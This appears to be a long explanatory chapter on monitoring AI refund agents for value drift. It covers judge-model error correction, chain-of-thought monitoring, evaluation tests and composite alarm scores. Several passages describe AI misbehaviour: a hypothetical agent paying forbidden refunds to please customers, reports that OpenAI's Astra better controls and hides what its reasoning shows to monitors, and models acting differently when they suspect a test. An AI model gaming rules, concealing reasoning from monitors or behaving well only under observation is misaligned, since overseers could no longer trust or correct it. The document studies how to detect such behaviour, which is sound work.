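true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured both figures for GPT-5.4 on a different task, deciding whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs, a sensitivity of 0.871, and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 0.968. If the refund judge errs at the same rates and flags 10% of refunds, the corrected rate is (0.10 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or 8.1%.

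The correction matters more at lower rates. If the judge flags 4% of refunds, only about 1% of all refunds are forbidden, and more than three quarters of the flags are false. If it flags 2%, the formula gives a negative number, which the company should read as zero and as a sign that its estimate of specificity may be wrong.

The corrected rate of 8.1% is also uncertain. It relies on only 164 labelled cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11.5% by Lee and colleagues' method, even if the judge has read millions of refunds. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, because permitted refunds far outnumber forbidden ones, so the company would gain most by labelling more permitted refunds. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten cases of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest. In one of their examples, with 30% of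 cases flagged, an interval narrower than ten percentage points required about 200 labelled cases.

By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's roughly 1,000 alerts are weak evidence of the true rate of misbehaviour. If none of the 20 million records contained misbehaviour, a monitor that wrongly flagged 0.005% of them would still produce 1,000 alerts.

The formula can also make the estimate worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines two situations where this happens. In one, the judge does little better than chance, so the denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is close to zero. Dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimates. Overestimating the specificity by one percentage point raises a low corrected rate by about 1.2 points if the denominator is 0.84, and by about 5 points if it is 0.2.

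The other situation arises when a company reuses error rates it measured on a different model. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one of Fiedler's biology comparisons, using the same error rates for the two models made the better one appear worse, and the confidence interval excluded the true value. The refund company therefore needs new labels when it changes its agents' model, even if it keeps its judge.

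Fiedler found that a different method, PPI++, is more stable when the judge is weak. It takes the rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rate on all records and its flag rate on that sample. But Lee and colleagues show that such methods can become biased when the mix of labelled cases differs from the mix of live ones. PPI++ is the better choice if the company labels a fresh random sample every week. If the labels are older, the formula above is safer, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed.

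### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and this can reveal a motive. For example, a refund agent might write that the customer will give it a bad rating unless it pays the refund, and then record the kettle as damaged.

In late 2026 the absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence than it used to be. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI tested this control by asking models to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of around 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in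 1.7%. The researcher's reply in March, that the monitor would probably detect an agent planning to evade it, relied on models' apparent inability to control their reasoning in this way.

OpenAI also compared monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. The two that saw the reasoning still did substantially better than the one that saw only the actions. But they mostly did worse on Astra than on Sol, while the actions-only monitor did better on Astra. Much of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, except in two tests, where it gave a plausible independent reason for an answer that something else had influenced.

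This finding has limits. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text, so tasks that require long reasoning should still leave traces. Astra also broke fewer rules than Sol in OpenAI's alignment tests. But OpenAI expects that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

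Others are more pessimistic. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* says the chances are "very high" that within a year written reasoning will no longer be able to do its present job. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes safety experts who fear that Astra's design will encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture did not cause the increase in control.

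The refund company should investigate if an agent's written reasoning states a plan to break the policy, but it should not raise an agent's score because the reasoning shows no such plan. The company should also not assume that it will have access to the reasoning. Even Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Standing test tasks

Besides replaying its fixed set of cases, the company can add a fictitious customer with an expired warranty to an agent's queue every week and check whether the agent gives a refund. These tests produce cases that may not appear in ordinary traffic for months, and they can show whether the judge notices a forbidden refund. But they measure only the rules that someone thought to test.

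To test Astra realistically before release, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past internal coding tasks. It kept each conversation up to the last step and let Astra take that step, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs as severe, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These counts are enough to compare the two models, but they provide little evidence about any single type of misbehaviour.

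An agent that suspects a test may also behave better than usual. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and Sol's did in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% for the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, but this filter misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. In Apollo's tests, Astra voiced suspicion in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence in either direction, because Astra voiced suspicion so often and testing lasted only three days.

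### Measurements inside the model

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word, could in principle reveal things its text does not. OpenAI already uses classifiers to monitor Astra's activations for signs that it is about to produce harmful content. When a classifier detects these signs, the system pauses the output while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful.

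These classifiers look for misuse, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI names activation monitoring as one possible alternative to reading the chain of thought but is still investigating it, so there is little basis yet for using it to measure value drift. The classifiers must also be retrained for each model because activation patterns differ. They require access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model through an API does not have, so the refund company can leave this source of evidence to its supplier.

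### Overrides and complaints

Staff who reverse an agent's decision and customers who complain provide evidence that doesn't depend on any model's judgement. This evidence takes little effort to collect, and it can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, as the complaints about Claude Code did.

But people report only what they notice and mind. Customers may complain when a valid claim is refused, but they have no reason to complain about receiving a forbidden refund, so complaints may fall as agents grant more of these refunds. Staff overrides also miss cases, because they occur only in cases that staff open. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations that users flagged for factual errors, but warns that error rates in those conversations are much higher than in normal use. The refund company should likewise use complaints to find cases and test its judge, but should not use the number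 of complaints to estimate how often agents break the policy.

### Sampling and cost

The company's 10,000 agents handle 3.5 million conversations a week. It needs a random sample of these to estimate how often agents break the policy, but its reviewers will find the most forbidden refunds by reading the riskiest conversations first. Most companies want to do both, but putting the two kinds of sample into one average biases the estimate.

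Suppose that reviewers read 1,000 conversations with large refunds and 1,000 of the rest, chosen at random within each group:

| | Conversations | Forbidden refunds | Read | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large refunds | 50,000 | 5,000 (10%) | 1,000 | 100 |
| All others | 3,450,000 | 17,250 (0.5%) | 1,000 | 5 |

The reviewers find 105 forbidden refunds in 2,000 conversations, or 5.3%, but the true rate is 0.64%. To correct this, the company has to weight each conversation by the number of conversations it represents, which is 50 for the large refunds and 3,450 for the others. The weighted estimate is (100 × 50 + 5 × 3,450) / 3,500,000, or 0.64%. Without weights, the figure would rise to about 7.6% if reviewers read 1,500 large refunds and 500 others the next week, even though no agent had changed.

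More than three quarters of the forbidden refunds are in the group that looks safe, so a company that reads only the conversations that look risky would never see most of them. The random sample contains only five forbidden refunds, so the true rate among the other conversations could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

A judge model can read much larger samples, but its cost also adds up. Li paid $0.00156 for each verdict by a strong judge and an eighth of that for a cheap one. At those prices, running the strong judge on everything would cost the refund company about $5,500 a week. Running the cheap judge on everything and the strong one on a random 10% would cost about $1,200. But Li's texts were only about 600 tokens long, and an agent's full record can be many times longer.

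Li also tested a method in which the strong judge reads a small share of each type of conversation, and the share rises as evidence of a decline accumulates in that judge's own verdicts. In a partly synthetic test, this detected a local fall in quality at 21% to 28% of the cost of judging everything with the strong model, though it took longer. Using the cheap judge's scores to decide when to look more closely worked badly. One such rule cost almost 90% as much as a full review, and another never triggered a closer look because the cheap judge rated everything too highly. The minimum share also has to stay above zero, because weighting can't correct for conversations that had no chance of being read.

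Some monitoring now comes with the model. OpenAI has extended its misalignment monitoring to outside customers' use of Astra with tools, which it says takes significant compute. The system looks for agents that exceed their instructions, for example by moving sensitive data or deleting files. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can have its alerts sent to their own security teams. It does not monitor the older Chat Completions interface, and for some requests through the newer one it can't link the separate steps into a complete record. It may also miss violations of a company's own rules, such as a refund paid on day 35 under a 30-day policy, so the company still needs its own checks.

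## Combining the measurements into one score

The refund company has several measurements of each agent in different units: the percentage of refunds that break the policy, the minutes the agent takes per case, and a judge model's courtesy rating from 1 to 5. To get one score, the company has to convert them to a common scale (normalising), decide how much each one counts (weighting) and combine them (aggregation). Statisticians make the same choices when they rank countries by innovation or development. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote a standard guide, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008).

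### Putting the measurements on one scale

A scale needs two end points. The company might score compliance at 100 if an agent paid no refunds that broke the policy, and at 0 if at least 10% of its refunds did. It might score speed at 100 for an average of two minutes per case and at 0 for an average of twelve.

These end points can matter as much as the weights. Suppose that compliance counts for half of the score, and speed and courtesy for a quarter each. A sound agent makes 1% of its refunds against the rules and scores 90 for both speed and courtesy. A drifting agent with the refund habit makes 3% of its refunds against the rules, but scores 98 for both speed and courtesy because its customers are quickly satisfied. If the company used the percentage of permitted refunds as the compliance score, the sound agent would get 94.5 overall and the drifting agent 97.5. On the scale that reaches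 0 at 10% forbidden refunds, the sound agent gets 90 overall and the drifting agent 84.

Many composite indicators take the end points of their scales from the data. Min-max normalisation, one of nine methods in the OECD handbook, gives the worst performer 0 and the best 100. If the share of permitted refunds ranges from 96% to 100% across the fleet, an agent at 98% gets 50. If a different agent then falls to 60%, the score of the agent at 98% rises to 95, although its work hasn't changed.

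Such outliers don't distort rankings, but rankings, like other comparisons within the fleet, don't show a decline that all agents share. A z-score, which is an agent's distance from the current fleet average in standard deviations, stays the same if every agent declines by the same amount. The company therefore needs scales with fixed end points, taken from its policy, for an alarm. It can still use ranks to decide which agents to review first.

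The combined score also needs a rule for missing measurements. If an agent has no courtesy rating one week, a program could fill the gap with the fleet average. That is reasonable if the gap is unrelated to how the agent behaved. But if the logging tool fails mainly when an agent retries a blocked refund, the average would hide the worst cases. The OECD handbook notes that no statistical test can detect gaps that depend on the missing values themselves. It is safer to show the gap next to the score, and to have someone investigate if the compliance measurement is missing.

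### Choosing the weights

The handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them. Even choosing equal weights means judging every measurement to be worth the same. Equal weights can also unintentionally favour whichever quality has the most measurements. If the company tracks compliance with one measurement and speed with three (time to first reply, time to resolution and messages per case), speed makes up 75% of the score.

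The three speed measurements would probably rise and fall together, so the company would be counting much the same thing three times. It could drop two of them or divide one weight among the three. But the OECD cautions against doing this based on correlation alone. In its example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet they might still describe different aspects of how firms adopt technology. Forbidden refunds and customer satisfaction might also rise together, and the company would want to count them separately.

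Statistical methods can derive weights from the data, but those weights don't reflect how important each measurement is. Principal components analysis finds the combinations of measurements that account for most of the variation between agents, and it gives little weight to a measurement that doesn't vary with the others. In a healthy fleet, the few forbidden refunds may be unrelated to speed or courtesy, so compliance would get a low weight however much a violation matters. Weighting by data quality has a similar drawback, since it could give speed more weight than compliance with the refund policy just because a timer is more reliable than a judge model.

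It is more useful to have the people responsible for the policy set the weights. In a budget allocation, each expert distributes a fixed number of points among the measurements, and the OECD considers this workable for up to about 10 or 12 measurements. The experts should know that the weights in an average determine how much of one measurement makes up for a loss in another. With weights of 0.5 for compliance and 0.25 for speed, an agent can make up for one lost point of compliance with two points of speed. On the scales above, this means that working 12 seconds faster per case offsets one more forbidden refund per thousand. The policy's owner can say whether that is acceptable. If no gain in speed would justify the extra refund, the company should not average the two measurements.

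### Four ways to combine them

The weighted mean multiplies each normalised measurement by its weight and adds the results:

M = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The geometric mean raises each measurement to the power of its weight and multiplies:

G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × x₃^w₃

The minimum uses the lowest measurement as the score. A mean with a veto rule uses the weighted mean but also triggers an alarm if one chosen measurement falls below its own threshold.

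The table shows all four methods applied to five invented agents. Compliance has a weight of 0.5, speed and courtesy have weights of 0.25 each, and a score below 80 raises an alarm. The veto applies when compliance is below 75, which means a forbidden-refund rate above 2.5%.

| Agent | Compliance | Speed | Courtesy | Weighted mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Mean with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
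| Sound | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Mild refund habit | 70 | 98 | 98 | 84 | 82.8 | 70, alarm | 84, veto alarm |
| Stronger refund habit | 62 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 78.7, alarm | 62, alarm | 81, veto alarm |
| Curt but compliant | 95 | 95 | 55 | 85 | 82.9 | 55, alarm | 85 |
| Slightly weak throughout | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78, alarm | 78, alarm | 78, alarm | 78, alarm |

The weighted mean flags neither of the agents with the refund habit because their speed and courtesy offset their violations. The OECD calls this compensability. Its handbook uses the Technology Achievement Index to show how much an average can hide. Finland scores 74 and Japan 70, but Finland has 19 out of 100 for patents and full marks for telephones, electricity and university education, while Japan has 100 for patents and 21 for internet use. The two governments would need nearly opposite advice.

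The geometric mean reduces compensation, though perhaps less than expected. If speed and courtesy are both 100, the weighted mean raises an alarm when compliance falls below 60, and the geometric mean when it falls below 64. The difference grows as scores get lower. When compliance is 30 and speed is 90, one point of compliance is worth six points of speed in the geometric mean but two in the weighted mean. If any measurement is zero, the geometric mean is zero, so one faulty courtesy reading of 0 would give a sound agent the lowest possible score.

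Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) explain why changing the type of mean does not stop good results from offsetting bad ones. Power means, including the geometric mean, are ordinary averages of transformed values (logarithms, for the geometric mean), so the offsetting still happens on the transformed scale.

Using the minimum as the score prevents high readings from offsetting low ones, but it treats every measurement as equally serious. In the table, it raises an alarm for every agent except the sound one. If the company lowered the threshold to 60, only the curt agent would trigger an alarm, and both agents with the refund habit would pass. The minimum also becomes less reliable as the company adds measurements, because each one adds another chance of an accidental low reading.

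The veto rule flags the two agents that break the policy and the one that is weak throughout. The curt agent passes, which is right only if the company considers courtesy less important. The veto also creates a sharp cutoff, so an agent at 75.1 passes and one at 74.9 doesn't, although the difference is two refunds in ten thousand.

The handbook also describes a multi-criteria ranking, based only on which performer is better on each measurement. This prevents a good result on one measurement from offsetting a bad result on another, but it involves comparing possible orders of the performers, and ten agents can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. The refund company would also learn which agents are worse than others, but not whether any of them is acceptable.

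Before relying on any of these rules, the company should check how much its alarms depend on its design choices. The OECD recommends recomputing the indicator with different weights, scales and aggregation rules, and with individual measurements left out. In the table, the weighted mean misses the agent with the mild refund habit if compliance has a weight below about 0.64 and speed and courtesy share the rest equally. Reasonable designers could choose a weight on either side of that figure, so their choice determines whether this agent triggers an alarm. The agent that is weak throughout triggers an alarm with any weights.

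### The Agent Stability Index

Rath's Agent Stability Index is a weighted mean of 12 measurements in four groups. Each measurement runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the agent behaves exactly as it did in its first 20 interactions, or that its work shows no instability.

| Group | Weight | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent requests; stability of the written reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
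| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agent calls; in what order; with what parameters |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement; messages needed to hand over a task; adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in answer length; new kinds of error; share of interactions that need human intervention |

The index averages the three measurements in each group and then combines the groups:

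ASI = 0.30 × responses + 0.25 × tools + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × boundaries

A program recomputes the score over a rolling window of 50 interactions and detects drift when the score stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. Detection takes at least 52 interactions if the window moves forward one interaction at a time, or at least 150 if the windows don't overlap.

Rath does not derive the weights from data, and they allow an agent's behavioural boundaries to collapse without triggering an alarm. In the simulations, untreated agents started at 0.94. Suppose an agent scores 0.94 on all 12 measurements and its scores for behavioural boundaries then fall to zero. It makes new kinds of errors, its answers vary wildly in length, and people have to step in at every interaction. The index falls to 0.80 × 0.94, or 0.752, which is still too high to trigger an alarm.

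The collapse of any other group would trigger an alarm. The index would fall to 0.705 if either the tool group or the coordination group collapsed, and to 0.658 if response consistency did. If a supplier renamed all of an agent's tools, the three tool measurements could drop close to zero and trigger an alarm, even if customers noticed no difference.

The human intervention rate has the least influence on the index, although Rath calls it "the ultimate drift indicator". It shares a weight of 0.20 with two other measurements, so its own weight is about 0.067. If an operator overruled the agent every time and this measurement alone fell from 0.94 to zero, the index would still be 0.877, well above the alarm threshold.

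The paper uses two cut-offs besides 0.75. A score below 0.85 counts as "detectable drift", which the simulated agents reached after a median of 73 interactions. When the paper compares performance, it classes agents below 0.70 as drifting and those above 0.85 as stable. The projected task success rate was 50.6% for the drifting group and 87.3% for the stable one. This comparison leaves out agents between 0.70 and 0.85, a range that includes the 0.75 alarm threshold, so it provides little evidence about how an agent performs when the alarm goes off.

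These results all come from 847 simulated workflows: 412 in enterprise automation, 289 in financial analysis and 146 in compliance monitoring. The simulation also barely tested the weights. Over 500 interactions, the group that Rath describes as declining fastest lost 46%, and the most resilient group lost 45%. When all the groups decline together, almost any weights will produce an alarm. An agent that goes wrong in one respect but stays steady in the others, as the refund agent does, is harder to catch.

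Companies that adapt the index must decide how to convert measurements with no upper limit, such as the chi-squared statistic for tool selection, to a scale from 0 to 1, because the paper doesn't give a formula. They must also decide how to handle groups of measurements that don't apply, such as coordination at the refund company, where agents work alone. If the company divides that group's weight proportionally among the others, the agent whose behavioural boundaries have collapsed scores 0.689 and raises an alarm. If it enters a perfect 1 for coordination instead, the same agent scores 0.767 and passes.

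### The Viability Index

The Viability Index from *Governing What You Cannot Observe* starts from limits, which gives its zero point a clearer meaning. For each of three constraints, it measures how much room is left:

margin = (limit − measured value) / limit

A margin of 1 means no sign of trouble, 0 means that the value has reached its limit, and a negative margin means that it has gone beyond. The safety margin concerns how far the mix of transaction outcomes and tool calls has moved from its reference. Fairness concerns the largest gap in blocking rates between one group of customers and the rest, with a limit of 25 percentage points. The stability margin describes the monitoring system itself, which adjusts its own thresholds and can become erratic. The index limits ("clamps") each margin to the range from −1 to 1 and then takes a weighted mean:

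VI = 0.5 × safety + 0.3 × fairness + 0.2 × stability

Suppose that fairness and stability are perfect and safety is as bad as the scale allows. The index is then 0.5 × (−1) + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0, so even the worst safety breach can't make the index negative on its own. The worst fairness breach alone leaves it at 0.4, and the worst stability breach at 0.6. A negative index means that at least one limit has been crossed, but a positive one doesn't mean that all of them have been respected, as the paper acknowledges.

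Clamping adds to the problem because a margin reaches −1 when the measured value is twice its limit and stays there even if the value rises to ten times the limit. The paper also defines an unclamped score, which would be −4 at ten times the limit if the other two margins were perfect. This score is recorded but does not affect decisions.

A program also uses the index to predict when an agent will fail. It fits a straight line to the last 50 values and extends it to zero. If the index is VI and falls by b per operation, the program predicts that the agent will fail after VI / b more operations.

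The paper gives the example of an agent that pre-approves loans. The gap in blocking rates between a minority group and other applicants grows steadily, while nothing else changes much. After 300 applications the margins are 0.960 for safety, 0.376 for fairness and 0.833 for stability, which gives an index of 0.760. The index is falling by 0.000624 per application, so at that rate it would reach zero after another 1,219, at about application 1,519. But the gap crosses the fairness limit at about application 481. The prediction is more than a thousand applications too late because the high safety and stability margins keep the average up.

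The paper calls this prediction conservative because the index can reach zero only when some limit has already been crossed, which makes the predicted time an upper bound on the time to the first breach. It uses the index to forecast a later, system-wide failure and leaves single breaches to other checks. But a conservative estimate of the time to failure usually means an early one, so an operator who understood the word that way and planned an intervention around application 1,519 could act after the first breach.

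In this example the predicted failure would never happen. Once the gap in blocking rates reaches 50 percentage points, the fairness margin is clamped at −1, so if the other two margins stayed where they were, the index would level off at about 0.35. Extending a line through the fairness margin alone gives the right answer, application 481. The paper proposes such separate forecasts as an improvement, and an operator should use the earliest of them.

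In a second example, an attacker commits fraud by having the agent make five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination within 30 minutes. Each is just below the $5,000 at which a second person must approve, but they total $24,000. The index starts at 0.913 and barely changes. After four transfers, the agent's mix of tool calls has shifted by 0.00184 bits, well below the limit of 0.085, because a few extra transfers are not unusual.

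A separate rule blocks the fifth transfer. It looks for three or more transfers to one destination that are each below the approval limit but together exceed it. By then, four transfers totaling $19,200 have gone through, although the pattern was complete after three. The paper keeps this check outside the index because such a sequence is either present or absent, while a change in averages builds up gradually. The refund company could use a similar rule for several small refunds to one bank account.

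The paper's proposed system therefore classifies an agent by its worst constraint rather than by the average. It restricts the agent further if any limit has been crossed, the index falls below 0.3, or the predicted time to failure is short. In the loan example, the intervention at application 300 comes from a separate target for the gap in blocking rates. Both examples are calculated from assumed values, and the paper does not measure how often the system would detect real problems or raise false alarms.

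### An index from inside the model

Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Refusals*, base their Alignment Quality Index on the model's internal activations rather than an agent's actions. They give the model safe material, such as exam questions, and unsafe material, such as requests for help with crimes, and record the activations across its layers. Each item becomes a point in a space with many dimensions. If the safe and unsafe points form two compact clusters that are far apart, they infer that the model represents the difference well.

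The index combines two established measures of how well clusters separate. The Xie–Beni index (XBI) divides the spread within the clusters by the squared distance between their centres, so lower is better. The Calinski–Harabasz index (CHI) compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them, so higher is better. The formula inverts the first so that both point the same way:

AQI = λ × (1 / XBI) + (1 − λ) × CHI

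The default λ is 0.5. Borah and colleagues regard XBI as a measure of local compactness and CHI as one of global separation. But with only two clusters of fixed size, the two contain the same information. For n points divided equally between safe and unsafe, the definitions give:

CHI = ((n − 2) / 4) × (1 / XBI)

With 500 safe and 500 unsafe items, CHI is always 249.5 times 1/XBI, so an index that combines them counts the same information twice, a problem the OECD warns about. Changing λ therefore changes the size of the index but never which of two models scores higher.

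The index ranked four variants of Llama-2-Chat 7B, a 2023 model, in the same order as a judge model's scores did. After Borah and colleagues trained one variant further on ordinary conversations without any safety examples, the index fell from 0.85 to 0.68, while the judge's score fell only from 0.80 to 0.79. They interpret this as drift that appears inside the model before it affects the output. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish that the model later behaved worse, so the fall could also be a harmless change in its representations.

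In another test, Borah and colleagues increased the randomness with which the model chooses its words. The judge's score fell from 0.83 to 0.50, while the index fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. They consider this stability an advantage, and it does help when comparing versions of a model. But an operator who relies on the index could miss a decline in the output that customers receive.

The index has other limits. Borah and colleagues state that a score of 0.70 in one model may not mean the same as 0.70 in another, so the company would need a new baseline after every change of model. Outliers can distort the clusters, which may also partly reflect topic or vocabulary, and some attacks may evade the measure. The only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", and a refund on day 35 under a 30-day policy is probably not unsafe in the sense of the test prompts. The refund company's agents also share one model,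 so all 10,000 would get the same score unless the test includes each agent's memory and instructions.

### A hospital score with a single-measurement trigger

Hospitals in Britain's National Health Service have long used a composite score to decide when a patient needs urgent attention. The current version, NEWS2, is defined in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). Staff measure breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, and give each 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal. They add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent review, and 7 or more for an emergency assessment.

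*The NEWS scoring system* (Royal College of Physicians, 2017) lists the ranges in a one-page chart. A patient who takes 22 breaths a minute gets 2 points. An oxygen saturation of 95%, a pulse of 105 and a temperature of 38.5°C add 1 point each. The total is 5, which triggers an urgent review even though no single value is extreme. Another patient has normal values but has suddenly become confused, which is worth 3 points. A total of 3 usually leads only to an assessment by a nurse, but a 3 on any one measurement prompts an urgent review whatever the total, so this patient also sees a doctor.

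NEWS2 also limits compensation by giving a normal value 0 points and never scoring below 0, so an excellent pulse can't cancel out dangerous breathing. The refund company could copy this by giving no credit for speed or courtesy above a target of 90. The agent with the stronger refund habit would then have a mean of 76 instead of 81, low enough to trigger an alarm even without the veto. NEWS2 gives points for breathing that is either too slow or too fast. The company should likewise deduct points both for giving forbidden refunds and for refusing valid claims.

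NEWS2 is backed by a kind of evidence that no agent index yet has. According to the Royal College of Physicians, early evaluations found it as good as the best existing scores at identifying patients at risk of serious deterioration or death, and better than most. Later studies tested it in emergency departments and ambulances. The college says staff should not use it for children under 16 or pregnant women, and that it may be unreliable after a spinal cord injury. Some patients with chronic lung disease are scored on a separate oxygen scale because their recommended saturation is lower. Even for patients NEWS2 suits, the college insists that a clinician's concern overrides the score.

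### One number, several numbers or both

The best argument for a single score is that it can detect a problem too faint to see in any one measurement. Suppose four measurements vary independently by chance, each with a standard deviation of 4 points. Their average has a standard deviation of only 2. If an agent gets 5 points worse on all four, each measurement moves by 1.25 standard deviations, which is easy to dismiss as noise, but the average moves by 2.5 of its own. A single score can therefore help detect the patient with four slightly abnormal values and the agent that is slightly weak throughout.

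A single score also makes the trade-offs explicit. Reviewers who receive 12 separate figures per agent still have to decide which of two agents to investigate first, so they weigh the figures in their heads. Different reviewers will use different weights, and nobody can check them afterwards. The OECD similarly argues that the lack of objectively correct weights is no reason to reject composite indicators, as long as the whole process is transparent.

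The main argument for keeping a vector, a separate score for each measurement, is that it shows which measurement has fallen, which helps the company choose a correction. A vector also lets the company avoid setting some exchange rates between measurements, such as how many seconds a forbidden refund is worth. The main drawback is that false alarms add up. If each of 12 measurements has a 1% chance per week of crossing its threshold by accident, and the accidents are independent, 11.4% of sound agents will raise at least one false alarm each week, or about 1,140 agents in a sound fleet of 10,000.

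A hybrid method uses the total score to rank agents and detect broad, mild decline, but lets a few measurements trigger an alarm whatever the total is, because good results elsewhere should not offset them. It also keeps the component scores, so that every alarm includes the rule that triggered it and the measurements behind it. For the refund company, these measurements should include forbidden refunds, refused valid claims, and the rate at which staff overrule an agent, which has little influence in the Agent Stability Index. Speed and courtesy can stay in the average. Patterns such as several small refunds to one account need their own rules, and any employee who is worried about an agent should be able to request a review regardless of its score.

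The company should avoid adding a veto after every incident. Three vetoes with the same 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 300 sound agents a week, in addition to those flagged by the total. Each further veto would add nearly 100, and reviewers who mostly open false alarms have less time for the agents that are paying forbidden refunds.

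## Setting the threshold from costs, base rates and normal variation

So far the refund company has used a threshold of 80 without a reason for that number. To choose a threshold properly, it needs to know what each kind of error costs, how common drift is, and how much the scores of sound agents vary.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

Suppose that an agent has a probability p of having drifted, and the company must decide whether someone should review it. If the agent is sound, the review wastes an amount C_false. If the agent has drifted, leaving it alone costs C_miss, the loss that a review would have prevented. A review is worthwhile if the expected loss from skipping it is larger than the expected waste:

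p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Solving for p gives the cost rule:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If an unnecessary review costs $50 and a miss costs $5,000, the company should review any agent whose probability of drift exceeds 50 / 5,050, or about 1%. For agents right at that limit, it does about 100 unnecessary reviews for each drifted agent it finds. Rough cost estimates are enough, since lowering the cost of a miss to $2,500 only raises the limit to about 2%.

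C_miss should be the losses that the response would prevent, minus the cost of the response. If reviewers recognised only half of the drifted agents they checked, a review would prevent half as much loss, and the limit would again be about 2%.

Some losses, such as customers' trust, have no obvious price. The company can instead ask the policy's owner how many unnecessary reviews would be acceptable to find one drifted agent. An answer of 30 implies a limit of 1/31, or about 3%.

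### Turning a score into a probability

To estimate the chance that an agent with a given score has drifted, the company needs labelled cases, which are past agents whose records people have examined closely enough to decide whether they had drifted. It can group these cases by score and calculate the share that had drifted in each group. If 3 of 40 labelled agents with scores from 70 to 75 out of 100 had drifted, the estimate for an agent scoring 74 is 7.5%, not the 26% found by subtracting its score from 100. The true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

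With so few cases, it is better to fit a smooth curve to all of them, for example by logistic regression. The company should then test the curve on cases left out of the fit. If the curve is accurate, about one in ten of the agents given a 10% probability of having drifted will turn out to have done so.

Labelled cases of drift are scarce. If 0.2% of agents have drifted, a random sample of 1,000 contains about two. The company can label extra agents with low scores, which doesn't distort the share at each score as long as it picks them by score alone. It can also seed copies of its agents with misleading memories and score the results. But then the company itself decides how many of the labelled cases have drifted, and it has to correct for this. The correction uses odds, meaning the probability of drift divided by the probability of no drift:

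fleet odds at a score = labelled odds at that score × (overall fleet odds / overall labelled odds)

Suppose half of the labelled cases had drifted, including 90% of those with a score of 74. The odds of drift are then 9 among labelled cases with that score, 1 among all labelled cases, and 20 to 9,980, or about 0.002, across the fleet. Dividing the first figure by the second and multiplying by the third gives odds of 0.018, so an agent in the fleet with a score of 74 has only a 1.8% chance of having drifted, which is still enough for a review. The calculation assumes that seeded drift lowers the score about as much as natural drift does, which the company can check only by finding some natural cases.

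Labels from fraud investigators, regulators and analysts also arrive hours to months after the decision they concern, according to *Governing What You Cannot Observe*. The curve is therefore always based on past agents, and the company needs new labels whenever it changes the judge, the baseline or the agents' model.

### Rare drift and the share of correct alarms

Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 agents have drifted, and that an alarm catches 90% of the drifted agents but also flags 1% of the sound ones. The company gets 18 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so 15% of its alarms are right. A formula shows what this share depends on:

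odds that an alarm is right = (drifted agents / sound agents) × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

Here the odds are 0.002 × 90, or 0.18, so 15% of flagged agents have drifted. Catching all 20 drifted agents would raise that share only to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, with detection unchanged, would raise it to 64%.

The share also changes with the base rate, even if the alarm works exactly as before:

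| Drifted agents among 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2 | 100 | 2% |
| 20 | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 500 | 450 | 95 | 83% |

If a supplier's model replacements have caused drift before, an alarm just after a replacement is much more likely to reflect real drift than the same alarm in a week when nothing changed.

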